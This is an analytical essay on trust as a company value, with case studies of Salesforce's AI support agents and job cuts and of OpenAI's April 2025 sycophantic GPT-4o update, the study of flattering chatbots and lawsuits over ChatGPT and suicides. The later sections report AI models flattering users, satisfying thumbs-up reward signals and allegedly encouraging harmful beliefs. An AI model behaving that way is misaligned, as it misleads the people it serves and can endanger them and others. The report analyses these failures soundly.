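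But a contract can protect the buyer without foreseeing every case, by making the supplier pay for whatever goes wrong. A supplier that refuses this term is choosing to leave its customers partly unprotected and asking them to trust it instead.

Mayer and colleagues point out that people will cooperate with someone they don't trust if a third party would punish that person for bad conduct, or if they have no alternative.

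### What surveys find

Many people seem to use AI without trusting it much. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Americans were using chatbots more but remained highly sceptical of AI and its effect on society.

A 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement. According to Gallup (2026), the change was especially marked among young adults, who had also become more sceptical of how businesses use AI. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% of respondents did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, and 39% thought AI did more harm than good. Another 9% thought it did more good, down from 11% in 2025.

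Attitudes vary a good deal by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, conducted between 2024 and 2026. In most of these countries, majorities thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but nervousness was growing, and trust in institutions to manage the technology was uneven. The public-relations firm Edelman found that trust in technology companies had fallen by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026, with China among the few countries where it rose. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that Edelman's researchers think trust drives adoption and distrust hinders it.

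O'Neill thinks opinion polls are very bad guides to trust. Sensible people asked whether they trust schoolteachers would reply, "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. The Bentley-Gallup question covers every business that uses AI, and Edelman's figure covers technology companies in general, so neither shows whether people think a particular developer keeps its promises. The surveys do count against the idea that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Edelman's researchers may still be right that distrust slows adoption, since use might have grown faster without it.

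### When honesty pays

The claim that lost trust is costly can be put as a sum. Suppose customers' trust brings a company a yearly profit of π, and the company could betray that trust for a one-off gain of *G*. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Future profits from trust are then worth

π(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = π × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If the company has a chance *p* of being found out, and its customers would then leave for good, its expected loss is *p* times that amount. So honesty pays, counting only money, if

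*G* ≤ *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × π.

With a yearly profit of 10 and a one-off gain of 40, the answer depends heavily on the other two numbers.

| Discount factor | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 90 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 100% | 30 | No |
| 0.9 | 30% | 27 | No |

If discovery is certain, honesty is worthwhile at any discount factor of 0.8 or more. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is at least 44%.

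The formula may make honesty look more profitable than it is, because it assumes that every customer leaves at once. The law firm that cannot afford to move to a rival may stay with a supplier it no longer trusts. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) argues that one bad episode can hardly destroy a long-standing reputation for excellence, and that the damage comes late. If discovery cost the company only a third of its profit from trust, the loss would fall from 90 to 30, and betrayal would pay even if everyone found out.

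Guiso and colleagues note that a company can save effort by serving customers slightly less well, because nobody can easily prove it. This is a particular problem with AI, since a customer who gets a wrong answer cannot tell whether the developer skimped on testing or the question was too hard for any model. Outside audits, reports of failures and protection for employees who speak up make such hidden harms more likely to be discovered.

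Penalties help as well. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30% chance of discovery, honesty would be at least as profitable as dishonesty if getting caught also brought a penalty worth 43.3 or more today, since 0.3 × (90 + 43.3) is 40. Trust therefore works better alongside legal penalties than in place of them.

A race between companies can lower the discount factor, because a company that goes out of business can't collect future profits from trust. Suppose a company would use a discount factor of 0.9 if it were sure to survive, but it sees a one in six chance each year that rivals will put it out of business. Its discount factor falls to 0.9 × 5/6, or 0.75, and honesty is no longer the more profitable choice. A race also increases the gain from cutting corners if the first company to release a model takes most of the market.

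But a company that expects to grow has more to lose. If trust were worth 20 a year instead of 10, the expected losses in the table's second and third rows would double to 60 and 54, and honesty would be more profitable in both. AI companies often have reason to expect both fast growth and a real risk of failure, so honesty could be either more or less profitable for them. An executive who plans to leave next year may also care much less about future profits than the company should.

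### Is calculated trust still trust?

The economist Oliver Williamson thought it was mostly a mistake to talk about trust in business. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, retells one of his examples. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay for repairs in Amsterdam, and the London bank Hambros agreed to lend him £200,000 without a contract. The sociologist James Coleman described this as trust. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, replied that the bank had simply made a good bet. It knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him, so the word "trust" added nothing. Williamson accepted that people can trust each other in personal relationships, but considered "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms.

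This is a serious objection to making trust a company's guiding value. If the company is honest only when honesty passes the test above, its guiding value is long-run profit, and customers would learn more from estimating how likely it is to be caught being dishonest than from reading its list of values.

Cohen accepts much of Williamson's argument and applies it to Mayer and colleagues' definition, which he also reads as a description of taking a calculated risk. In his own account, to trust someone is to rely on their commitment. The bank still trusts the shipowner if it relies on his word for good financial reasons, but if it insists on an enforceable contract, it is not trusting him on that point.

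Cohen's reply shows how a customer can calculate and still trust. But the company has to deserve that trust, so it must keep its commitment even when breaking it would be profitable. Shleifer and Summers argue that many people do behave this way. Travellers, for instance, tip no less than regular customers do, even in restaurants they don't expect to visit again. Shareholders may therefore do best by appointing managers who will keep promises at the shareholders' expense, because workers and suppliers will make better deals with such a company.

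Guiso and colleagues make a related argument that companies should treat good service as a value employees must always respect, rather than a goal they may trade off against others. Employees then know not to let a customer down for extra profit, and colleagues can shun someone who treats customers badly, even when nobody could prove it in court. In effect, the company has adopted a priority rule for dealing with customers, which can be profitable overall, but only if employees don't recalculate the profit each time.

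### How investors can gain from a broken promise

Even a company with trustworthy managers may be taken over. Shleifer and Summers argue that shareholders benefit from implicit contracts when the company makes them, and can benefit again when a new owner breaks them. A firm might underpay young workers on the understanding that it will reward them later. Once those workers are older and cost more than they produce, shareholders would gain if the firm dismissed them. The existing managers refuse, so a buyer takes over the company and replaces them. Part of the premium the buyer pays over the shares' market value then comes from the workers' losses.

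Their main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of Trans World Airlines (TWA). They estimate that he paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over the earlier share price. The airline then saved at least $200 million a year by cutting the pay of pilots, machinists and flight attendants and hiring cheaper staff. Discounted at 25% a year, those savings were worth $800 million. The workers received a profit share and stock worth less than $200 million in return, so they lost at least $600 million, about 1.5 times the premium.

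Shleifer and Summers admit that TWA does not fit their theory well. Its union wages had been set under government regulation, and its managers seem to have fought the takeover to save their jobs, not to keep a promise. They also suspect the takeover made the airline more efficient. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Bengt Holmström found the TWA evidence compelling but too thin to generalise from. The case does show that a higher share price can come from taking money from workers as well as from running a company better.

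A buyer of an AI company could make a similar gain by raising prices for customers who had built their products on its model. Defenders of the case for trust can reply that future customers would notice and demand better terms. But the loss of trust would also hurt other companies. After the takeover of Trans Union, another American company, former employees said they would never again trust any large corporation. The buyer has no reason to consider the harm this does to other employers.

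Guarding trust may serve investors who hold their shares for many years, but not those who can sell at a high price today. The directors of a public benefit corporation are free to turn down such an offer to protect trust, if they want to.

### Stated values and kept ones

Guiso and colleagues tested whether a company's stated values are linked to its performance. In 2011 they collected the values listed on the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that 85% had a section on corporate culture. Innovation was the most common value, listed by 80% of companies, while 70% listed integrity or something close to it. The researchers found no significant link between advertised values and profitability, market value or the frequency of class-action lawsuits. But customer satisfaction was higher at companies that advertised integrity. Those companies may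 treat customers better, or the advertising itself may make customers more satisfied.

The results changed when the researchers used surveys of what employees thought. The Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, surveyed about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated how far they agreed that "management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical in business. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q, which measures how highly the stock market values a company relative to its assets, and a rise of 0.09 standard deviations in profitability.

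Happy employees may give good answers to every question, so the researchers compared companies whose employees gave similar answers about unrelated matters, such as physical safety at work, and still found a link between integrity and performance. They don't claim that integrity causes better performance. Successful companies may find it easier to keep their promises, and the sample consisted of firms that had applied to be on a list of the best employers. The main findings still held in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (Guiso et al., 2015).

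Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. One possible reason is that keeping promises costs money now, while share prices are slow to reflect the benefits. Companies that had received venture capital seemed to show no such drop. Companies with a shareholder who owned at least 5% of the stock tended to score lower on integrity, so having a powerful owner does not seem to solve the problem.

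Some investors press AI companies on these matters. Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, count customer loyalty and reputation among the factors that affect a company's finances. They report that shareholders in the United States and Canada filed about 55 proposals on AI in 2024 and 2025. In one, shareholders asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. That proposal won 37.7% of the independent vote but only 14.3% of the total. Makinde and Lee say share structures that give some owners extra votes are a major barrier to such proposals at many large technology companies.

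### Customers who succeed at others' expense

A company can be trustworthy to its customers and still do great harm to other people. A debt collector might recover far more money with an AI model that wears people down by phone. The collector meets its goal, trusts the AI company that supplied the model and renews its contract, while the debtors have no say. Baier warns that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice and fellowship do.

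Such harm also may not affect a company's profits. In Youngstown, Ohio, steel companies laid off thousands of workers in the late 1970s, and one of the largest employers, Youngstown Sheet and Tube, had changed owners twice. Shleifer and Summers report that the median price of a used home there fell by 23% in 1981, while the national median rose slightly. They estimate that local homes may have lost more than $1 billion in value. The takeovers caused only part of this loss, since other mills were also laying off workers. Shareholders gained nothing from the homeowners' losses, but they had no financial reason to prevent them.

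Supporters of trust as a guiding value reply that customers care about outsiders and will leave a supplier that harms them. Some will, but this protects outsiders only when customers find out about the harm, object to it and can switch suppliers. If the harm stays hidden, the people who lose most from it may get no help.

The other reply is that a company should deserve the trust of everyone it affects, including people who buy nothing from it. This is a better ideal, but the company must still decide whose claim comes first, which is the problem trust was supposed to solve. A debtor and a debt collector, for example, want different things from the same model.

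A floor can settle part of that conflict. In the invented release decision, the early release is the better choice on customer success alone, but a floor of −5 rules it out. Customer success can then guide the remaining choices, such as which customer problems to fix during the delay.

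## Salesforce: stated values and the cutting of support jobs

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers. Since 2024 it has also sold Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that answer questions and carry out tasks with little human help. By May 2026 Agentforce was bringing in more than $1 billion a year, as Fisher reports in *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (2026).

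Salesforce lists five values, which it says guide every decision:

- Trust, its "#1 value", covers security, reliable service, openness and keeping commitments.
- Customer success means helping customers do well, so that they can do the same for their own customers.
- Innovation means products that are easy to use and quick to pay off.
- Equality means a more inclusive workplace and a more equal world for employees, customers, partners and society.
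- Sustainability means cutting the company's carbon emissions and considering the environment when it designs and runs AI.

The company also promises to make the world better for all its stakeholders, including shareholders, employees, customers, communities and the planet. Its five values don't match this list well. None mentions investors, and employees appear mainly under equality, which is about inclusion and not job security.

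Communities benefit from Salesforce's giving. Marc Benioff, its co-founder and chief executive, writes in *The greatest platform for change* (Benioff, 2025) that the company commits 1% of its equity, technology and employees' time to good causes, and has given nearly $1 billion in grants. He also predicts that AI agents will let companies move people into work that needs creativity and critical thinking. Salesforce was already able to try this with its own support staff.

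### Agents on the help site

Salesforce put Agentforce on its customer help site in October 2024, according to VentureBeat. The company started with a four-week pilot for 200 users and later extended the service to everyone and to its telephone line.

Announcements differ on how many questions the agents resolve on their own. The figures below come from Benioff's interview with Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment*, from an announcement reprinted in Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Announces Pre-Packaged Agentforce Help Agent with Pay-Per-Resolution Pricing Model*, and from Salesforce's website.

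| Date | Conversations so far | Share resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 1 million | 85% | Kahn |
| January 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% | Salesforce |
| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million | 70% | Agile Brand Guide |
| September 2026 | Over 5 million | Over 63% | Salesforce |

These percentages probably don't all measure the same thing. If the agents had resolved 70% of the first 4.3 million conversations and 63% of the first 5 million, they would have resolved only about a fifth of the next 700,000. Salesforce may count resolutions in more than one way, or it may have updated the number of conversations without updating the percentage.

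A resolved conversation also doesn't always save staff any work. The help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, and some people who now ask the agent would once have read an article and never contacted support. This may explain why VentureBeat reported in mid-2025 that the agents resolved 84% of queries but had reduced support cases by only 5%.

### Where 4,000 jobs went

Benioff acknowledged that AI would change jobs. In July 2025 he wrote that some would disappear, as Fortune (2025) reported, and he had already stopped hiring customer service agents. But when Kahn asked whether he was moving support workers to other roles or shrinking the workforce, he said he was constantly moving people around. "The humans are not going away," he said, because AI still made too many mistakes to work without them.

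About a month after that interview appeared, Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the reaction. The team had almost certainly been shrinking for some time when Benioff spoke to Kahn. Nothing he told Kahn was strictly false, since 5,000 people remained, but a support worker who read the interview for news of her own job would have been misled.

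Salesforce replied to the press that it had redeployed hundreds of employees to areas such as sales and professional services. VentureBeat had earlier reported that 500 support engineers were redeployed. Both figures are far below the 4,500 support agents the company had hinted it would redeploy, according to March's (2025) *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*.

"Hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so more than 3,000 of the 4,000 jobs must have gone some other way. The company says the team shrank through redeployment and attrition. In a statement to People Matters for *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*, it denied actively cutting roles. If that is true, at least a third of the original team left and Salesforce hired nobody in their place. That is possible, but the company does not say in its statements how many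 people left by choice.

Whether Salesforce dismissed people or left posts empty as they resigned affects who was harmed. A dismissed support engineer loses her income, and perhaps the value of skills that are worth little at another firm. An engineer who resigns for a better job loses nothing when the company leaves her post empty. The person harmed is someone who would have applied for it, whom nobody lists as a stakeholder.

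Salesforce has openly laid people off since then, though not chiefly from support. In February 2026 it laid off just under 1,000 people, including some who worked on Agentforce itself (Semjonova, *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts*, 2026). In August it announced 133 more job cuts, many of them in engineering, and the official filings did not mention AI (Stan, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, 2026). Another round followed in November, but the company had not disclosed its size when Kanchwala reported on it in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'* (2026).

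### Did the service get worse?

Benioff said customers were about as satisfied with the AI agents as with human staff, and the company repeated this in 2026. The agents also work at all hours and in seven languages, so customers who need help at night or don't speak English have probably benefited.

The equal scores don't prove that the AI agents are as good as people, however, because the agents handle routine questions and leave the harder ones to people. If they were equally good, one would expect the agents to score higher. A former employee accused Benioff of lying and wrote that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". This is only one person's account, but nearly all the evidence against it comes from Salesforce, including a study it commissioned that ranked its help service first.

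To its credit, Salesforce publishes weekly performance figures for its help agent. The figures are useful evidence of trustworthiness in Onora O'Neill's sense, because customers can compare them with their own experience.

Salesforce has gone further with automation, agreeing in June 2026 to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, another maker of AI customer support agents (Salesforce, 2026). Some observers had expected it to repeat the experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments firm that replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and was hiring people again within a year.

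Results at the companies that buy Agentforce are a better test of customer success than Salesforce's own help site. Fisher reports that PenFed, an American credit union, expected to save nearly $1.6 million in 2026 with an agent that takes notes during calls. But TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* describes customers who, in August 2026, were still working out how to benefit from the product. Some buyers are doing well, but Agentforce's sales alone don't show how many.

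### The investors' campaign of 2022 and 2023

Salesforce had disappointed its workers before, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Benioff had built the company's culture around *ohana*, a Hawaiian word for family, and was a leading advocate of serving all stakeholders. During the pandemic the company hired 20,000 people in a single year. Growth then slowed, and activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, demanded lower costs and fewer expensive acquisitions.

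In January 2023 Salesforce announced that it would dismiss about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Benioff told the remaining staff that those leaving were friends and family. A second round of dismissals followed at the start of February, after a company meeting that Fortune (2023) called ominous, where he had hinted at more cuts but given no date.

The activist investors got much of what they wanted. Lev-Ram (2023) reports in *Marc Benioff says he can juggle empathy, cost cuts, and layoffs* that Salesforce appointed three new directors under pressure from activists and that its adjusted profit margin rose to 29.2%, the highest in its history. On 27 March, Elliott Investment Management, one of the most vocal activists, dropped its plan to nominate its own directors. Benioff told Lev-Ram that profitability was, for the moment, his "only strategy".

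He defended the layoffs as something no chief executive wants but every business sometimes has to do. That is plausible after such rapid hiring, and a company that never corrects overhiring may put more jobs at risk later. But revenue had risen by 14% in the latest quarter, so Salesforce's survival was not in danger. Its talk of family had also created an implicit contract with workers, and investors gained when the company broke it.

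Elliott and its allies could threaten Benioff's position because the board could remove him, but support workers in 2025 had no such power. The pressure on him was also less visible that year, when he presented the smaller support team as an achievement of his own product.

### Staff objections to immigration work

Salesforce's staff have also pressed it to consider people who are not its customers. In March 2018 Salesforce took on US Customs and Border Protection as a customer, supplying tools for recruitment and communications. That summer the agency was separating migrant children from their parents, and more than 650 Salesforce employees asked Benioff to reconsider the contract. Fortune (2018) reported that he called the separations immoral and had given money to legal groups helping the families, but kept the contract. The company said its products had no part in the separations. RAICES,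 a Texas charity for migrants, then turned down a donation from Salesforce, according to Fortune (2018).

The dispute returned in October 2025. KTVU's *Facing new controversy, Benioff issues apology for National Guard comments* recounts a New York Times report that Salesforce had offered its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants, to help it hire 10,000 new officers quickly. In February 2026, at a company meeting in Las Vegas, Benioff joked to visiting foreign employees that ICE agents were in the building to watch them.

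After CEO Marc Benioff joked about ICE, more than 1,400 employees signed a letter asking him to end Salesforce's business with the agency (HR Brew, *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment*, 2026). They also wanted him to condemn ICE's recent actions and bar immigration agents from using Salesforce software (Sen, *Salesforce Employees Demand CEO Marc Benioff Cut Ties With ICE*, 2026). The company's president told staff that leaders were listening and "appropriately adjusting" (Briefly, *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes*).

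The campaign continued after that answer. On 1 September 2026, students of the late Zen teacher Thích Nhất Hạnh, whom Benioff admired, delivered an open letter asking him to end the ICE contracts. *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (Madrid-Lilly, 2026) covered the delivery. Two weeks later, union organisers and activists protested at the company's annual conference.

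Salesforce can fairly say that ICE is a lawful agency, and that a software supplier has no mandate to decide which laws the government may enforce. Fewer than 2% of its employees signed the letter. But an immigrant can't judge from either point whether to trust the company. Taken literally, customer success means making the sale, because a good supplier helps ICE find 10,000 officers quickly if that is what it wants. Equality might mean refusing, but Salesforce gives no rule for resolving conflicts between its values.

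### What the ranking settled

The top two values seem to have affected how Salesforce introduced its agents. The company began with a small trial, kept people available for difficult questions and published results, all of which protected customers. Neither value covered what to do with support staff the company no longer needed. Keeping 9,000 of them or keeping 5,000 would have been consistent with all five values.

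Salesforce argues that everyone gained from a change it had to make anyway. Customers got faster help, and the company hired thousands of people elsewhere. Salesforce (2026) describes support engineers who retrained during working hours and moved to new jobs, where managers often rated them among their best hires. One now works on contract renewals and can fix the technical faults that make customers want to leave. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 13% on the year before. Paying 4,000 people for work that software could do would also have meant higher prices or less money for new products.

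Critics say that Salesforce put customers and investors ahead of its workers. They can point to ServiceNow, a rival that kept its headcount steady while AI agents handled 75% of support queries, according to observers quoted by Mitchell. Its example suggests that deep cuts were not inevitable, though ServiceNow may have had more new work for its staff.

The critics can also point to the company's share buybacks. In March 2026 Salesforce began buying back $25 billion of its own shares, half of a $50 billion programme (Salesforce, 2026). If each of the 4,000 support jobs cost $150,000 a year, keeping them all would have cost $600 million a year, or 2.4% of that purchase. Buybacks also help explain why earnings per share rose by 13% in the quarter to October although net income fell by 2.5%.

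Salesforce's shares fell sharply in December after a weak forecast, as Wheatley reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026), so it isn't clear that investors have benefited. Salesforce could afford the 4,000 salaries. That doesn't oblige it to pay for work it doesn't need, but it does weaken any claim that the company couldn't have offered more help to the people who had been doing that work.

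A guaranteed minimum would have protected Salesforce's support workers better than a ranking of values. Before launching its AI agents, the company could have promised another job or a fixed payment to every support worker the agents replaced. Salesforce maintains that keeping such workers almost always costs less than letting them go, so by its own reckoning the promise would have cost little.

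## ChatGPT: what users approve of and what is good for them

When someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how to reply to an angry brother, neither that person nor OpenAI has a figure for how much the answer helped. A company that buys a support agent from Salesforce, by contrast, can count the calls it no longer has to answer. OpenAI can see whether people liked an answer and whether they came back. In April 2025 it trained a model partly on what users liked, and had to withdraw it within days.

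### The April 2025 update

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. Besides flattering people, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

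OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

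The flattery came from the last stage of training. OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text and then on examples of ideal answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

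For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked good when tested alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the two answers score

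honest: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w*  flattering: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w*.

At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6, but at 0.4 the flattering one does, 7.2 to 6.8. The switch comes at one third, and training can pass that point without anyone wanting a flattering model. Choosing this weight is the same problem as choosing weights for stakeholders, except that here both signals are meant to serve the same person.

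### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm done by malicious users rather than bad advice given to well-meaning ones.

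OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got it seemed to like it. But OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the things it looks at in such tests. If it used them here, it was testing the model against the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to satisfy, so a good result was close to guaranteed.

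OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though the checks did not specifically identify sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, even though its metrics were favourable. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

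OpenAI's account is unusually frank, and the company deserves credit for withdrawing the update so quickly. It also promised to test models for sycophancy before release, and to let problems of personality, honesty and reliability block a release even when its metrics look good. This priority rule directly addresses the mistake, but it depends on managers listening to a few uneasy testers even when users are happy and a rival has just released a product.

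### Do people trust a model that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 leading models flattered users, using 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

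Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

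| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
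| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering model as more trustworthy, by between 6% and 9% in the first and third experiments. They trusted both its competence and its integrity more, and often described it as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

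The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, though they didn't disappear. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap in trust may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking praise. They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so they cannot show how talking to a flattering model every night for a year would affect someone. The effects could be much worse, or they could wear off as the praise becomes tiresome.

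### When the customer never finds out

Customer success, meaning that customers reach their own goals, was supposed to be a better guide than satisfaction or usage. It is hard to judge for ChatGPT because nearly everything OpenAI can easily measure improves when users are served badly. In the experiments, flattery made people worse at judging a quarrel but raised their ratings, trust and willingness to return, so a company that followed those figures would conclude that its customers were succeeding.

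A law firm whose AI model misses a clause will eventually hear about it from an unhappy client, but someone who gets bad personal advice may never realise it. If ChatGPT agrees with a man who won't apologise to his brother, he may conclude that his brother is unreasonable and remain grateful for the advice. If OpenAI surveyed users a month later, he would say the advice had worked out well. The survey would not include his brother, who suffers much of the harm and may never have used ChatGPT.

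One objection is that OpenAI has no business deciding what is good for adults, since some people want encouragement and know that they are getting it. This has some force, but users who are flattered have usually asked for advice, and people ask for advice to get a view that might differ from their own. Annette Baier's test distinguishes the two cases, because someone who asked for a pep talk would not mind learning that the model had aimed to please, while someone who asked whether they had been unfair would mind a great deal.

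### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people had also become attached to the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested online at once. Some had built their work around the old model's style, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

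Altman found some of the messages heartbreaking. He described users who asked for the old, more agreeable manner because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. A warm chatbot may comfort such a person and perhaps be a step towards talking to other people, but it may also make other people seem less necessary. OpenAI could not tell from the protests which effect the chatbot was having on a user, because both kinds of user would ask for the same thing.

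OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people. The notice was an improvement, because people whom a company encourages to rely on a product can reasonably expect a warning before it disappears, even if the company has good reasons to remove it.

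### The families' lawsuits

By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits from people who said ChatGPT had done far worse than flatter its users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. Others followed, and at the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to be handled together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

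Raine died two weeks before the April update, so that update cannot have caused his death. His family's complaint is about the ordinary GPT-4o, the version OpenAI went back to. If the allegations in a later case are true, the danger was not confined to GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his family's allegations that the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor, made dark remarks to keep him engaged, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he spoke of suicide. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

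Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But with so many people at risk, a small flaw in how the model responds could lead to many deaths.

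In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The second point also supports the family's case, because software that detected the danger so often could have done more about it. But it isn't obvious what ChatGPT should have done. Ending a conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and alerting parents or the police could stop others from asking for help at all.

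Much now depends on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that the company chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a product defect.

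OpenAI makes the same argument in three Florida lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is reasonable if the gunman asked questions that many innocent people ask, but much weaker if his conversations made his purpose plain.

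The victims of that shooting had no part in the conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and then himself, and she had no part in his conversations with ChatGPT either. One lawsuit over their deaths is in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Flattery can therefore harm people who never chose to trust the model, if it persuades a user that his delusions about them are true.

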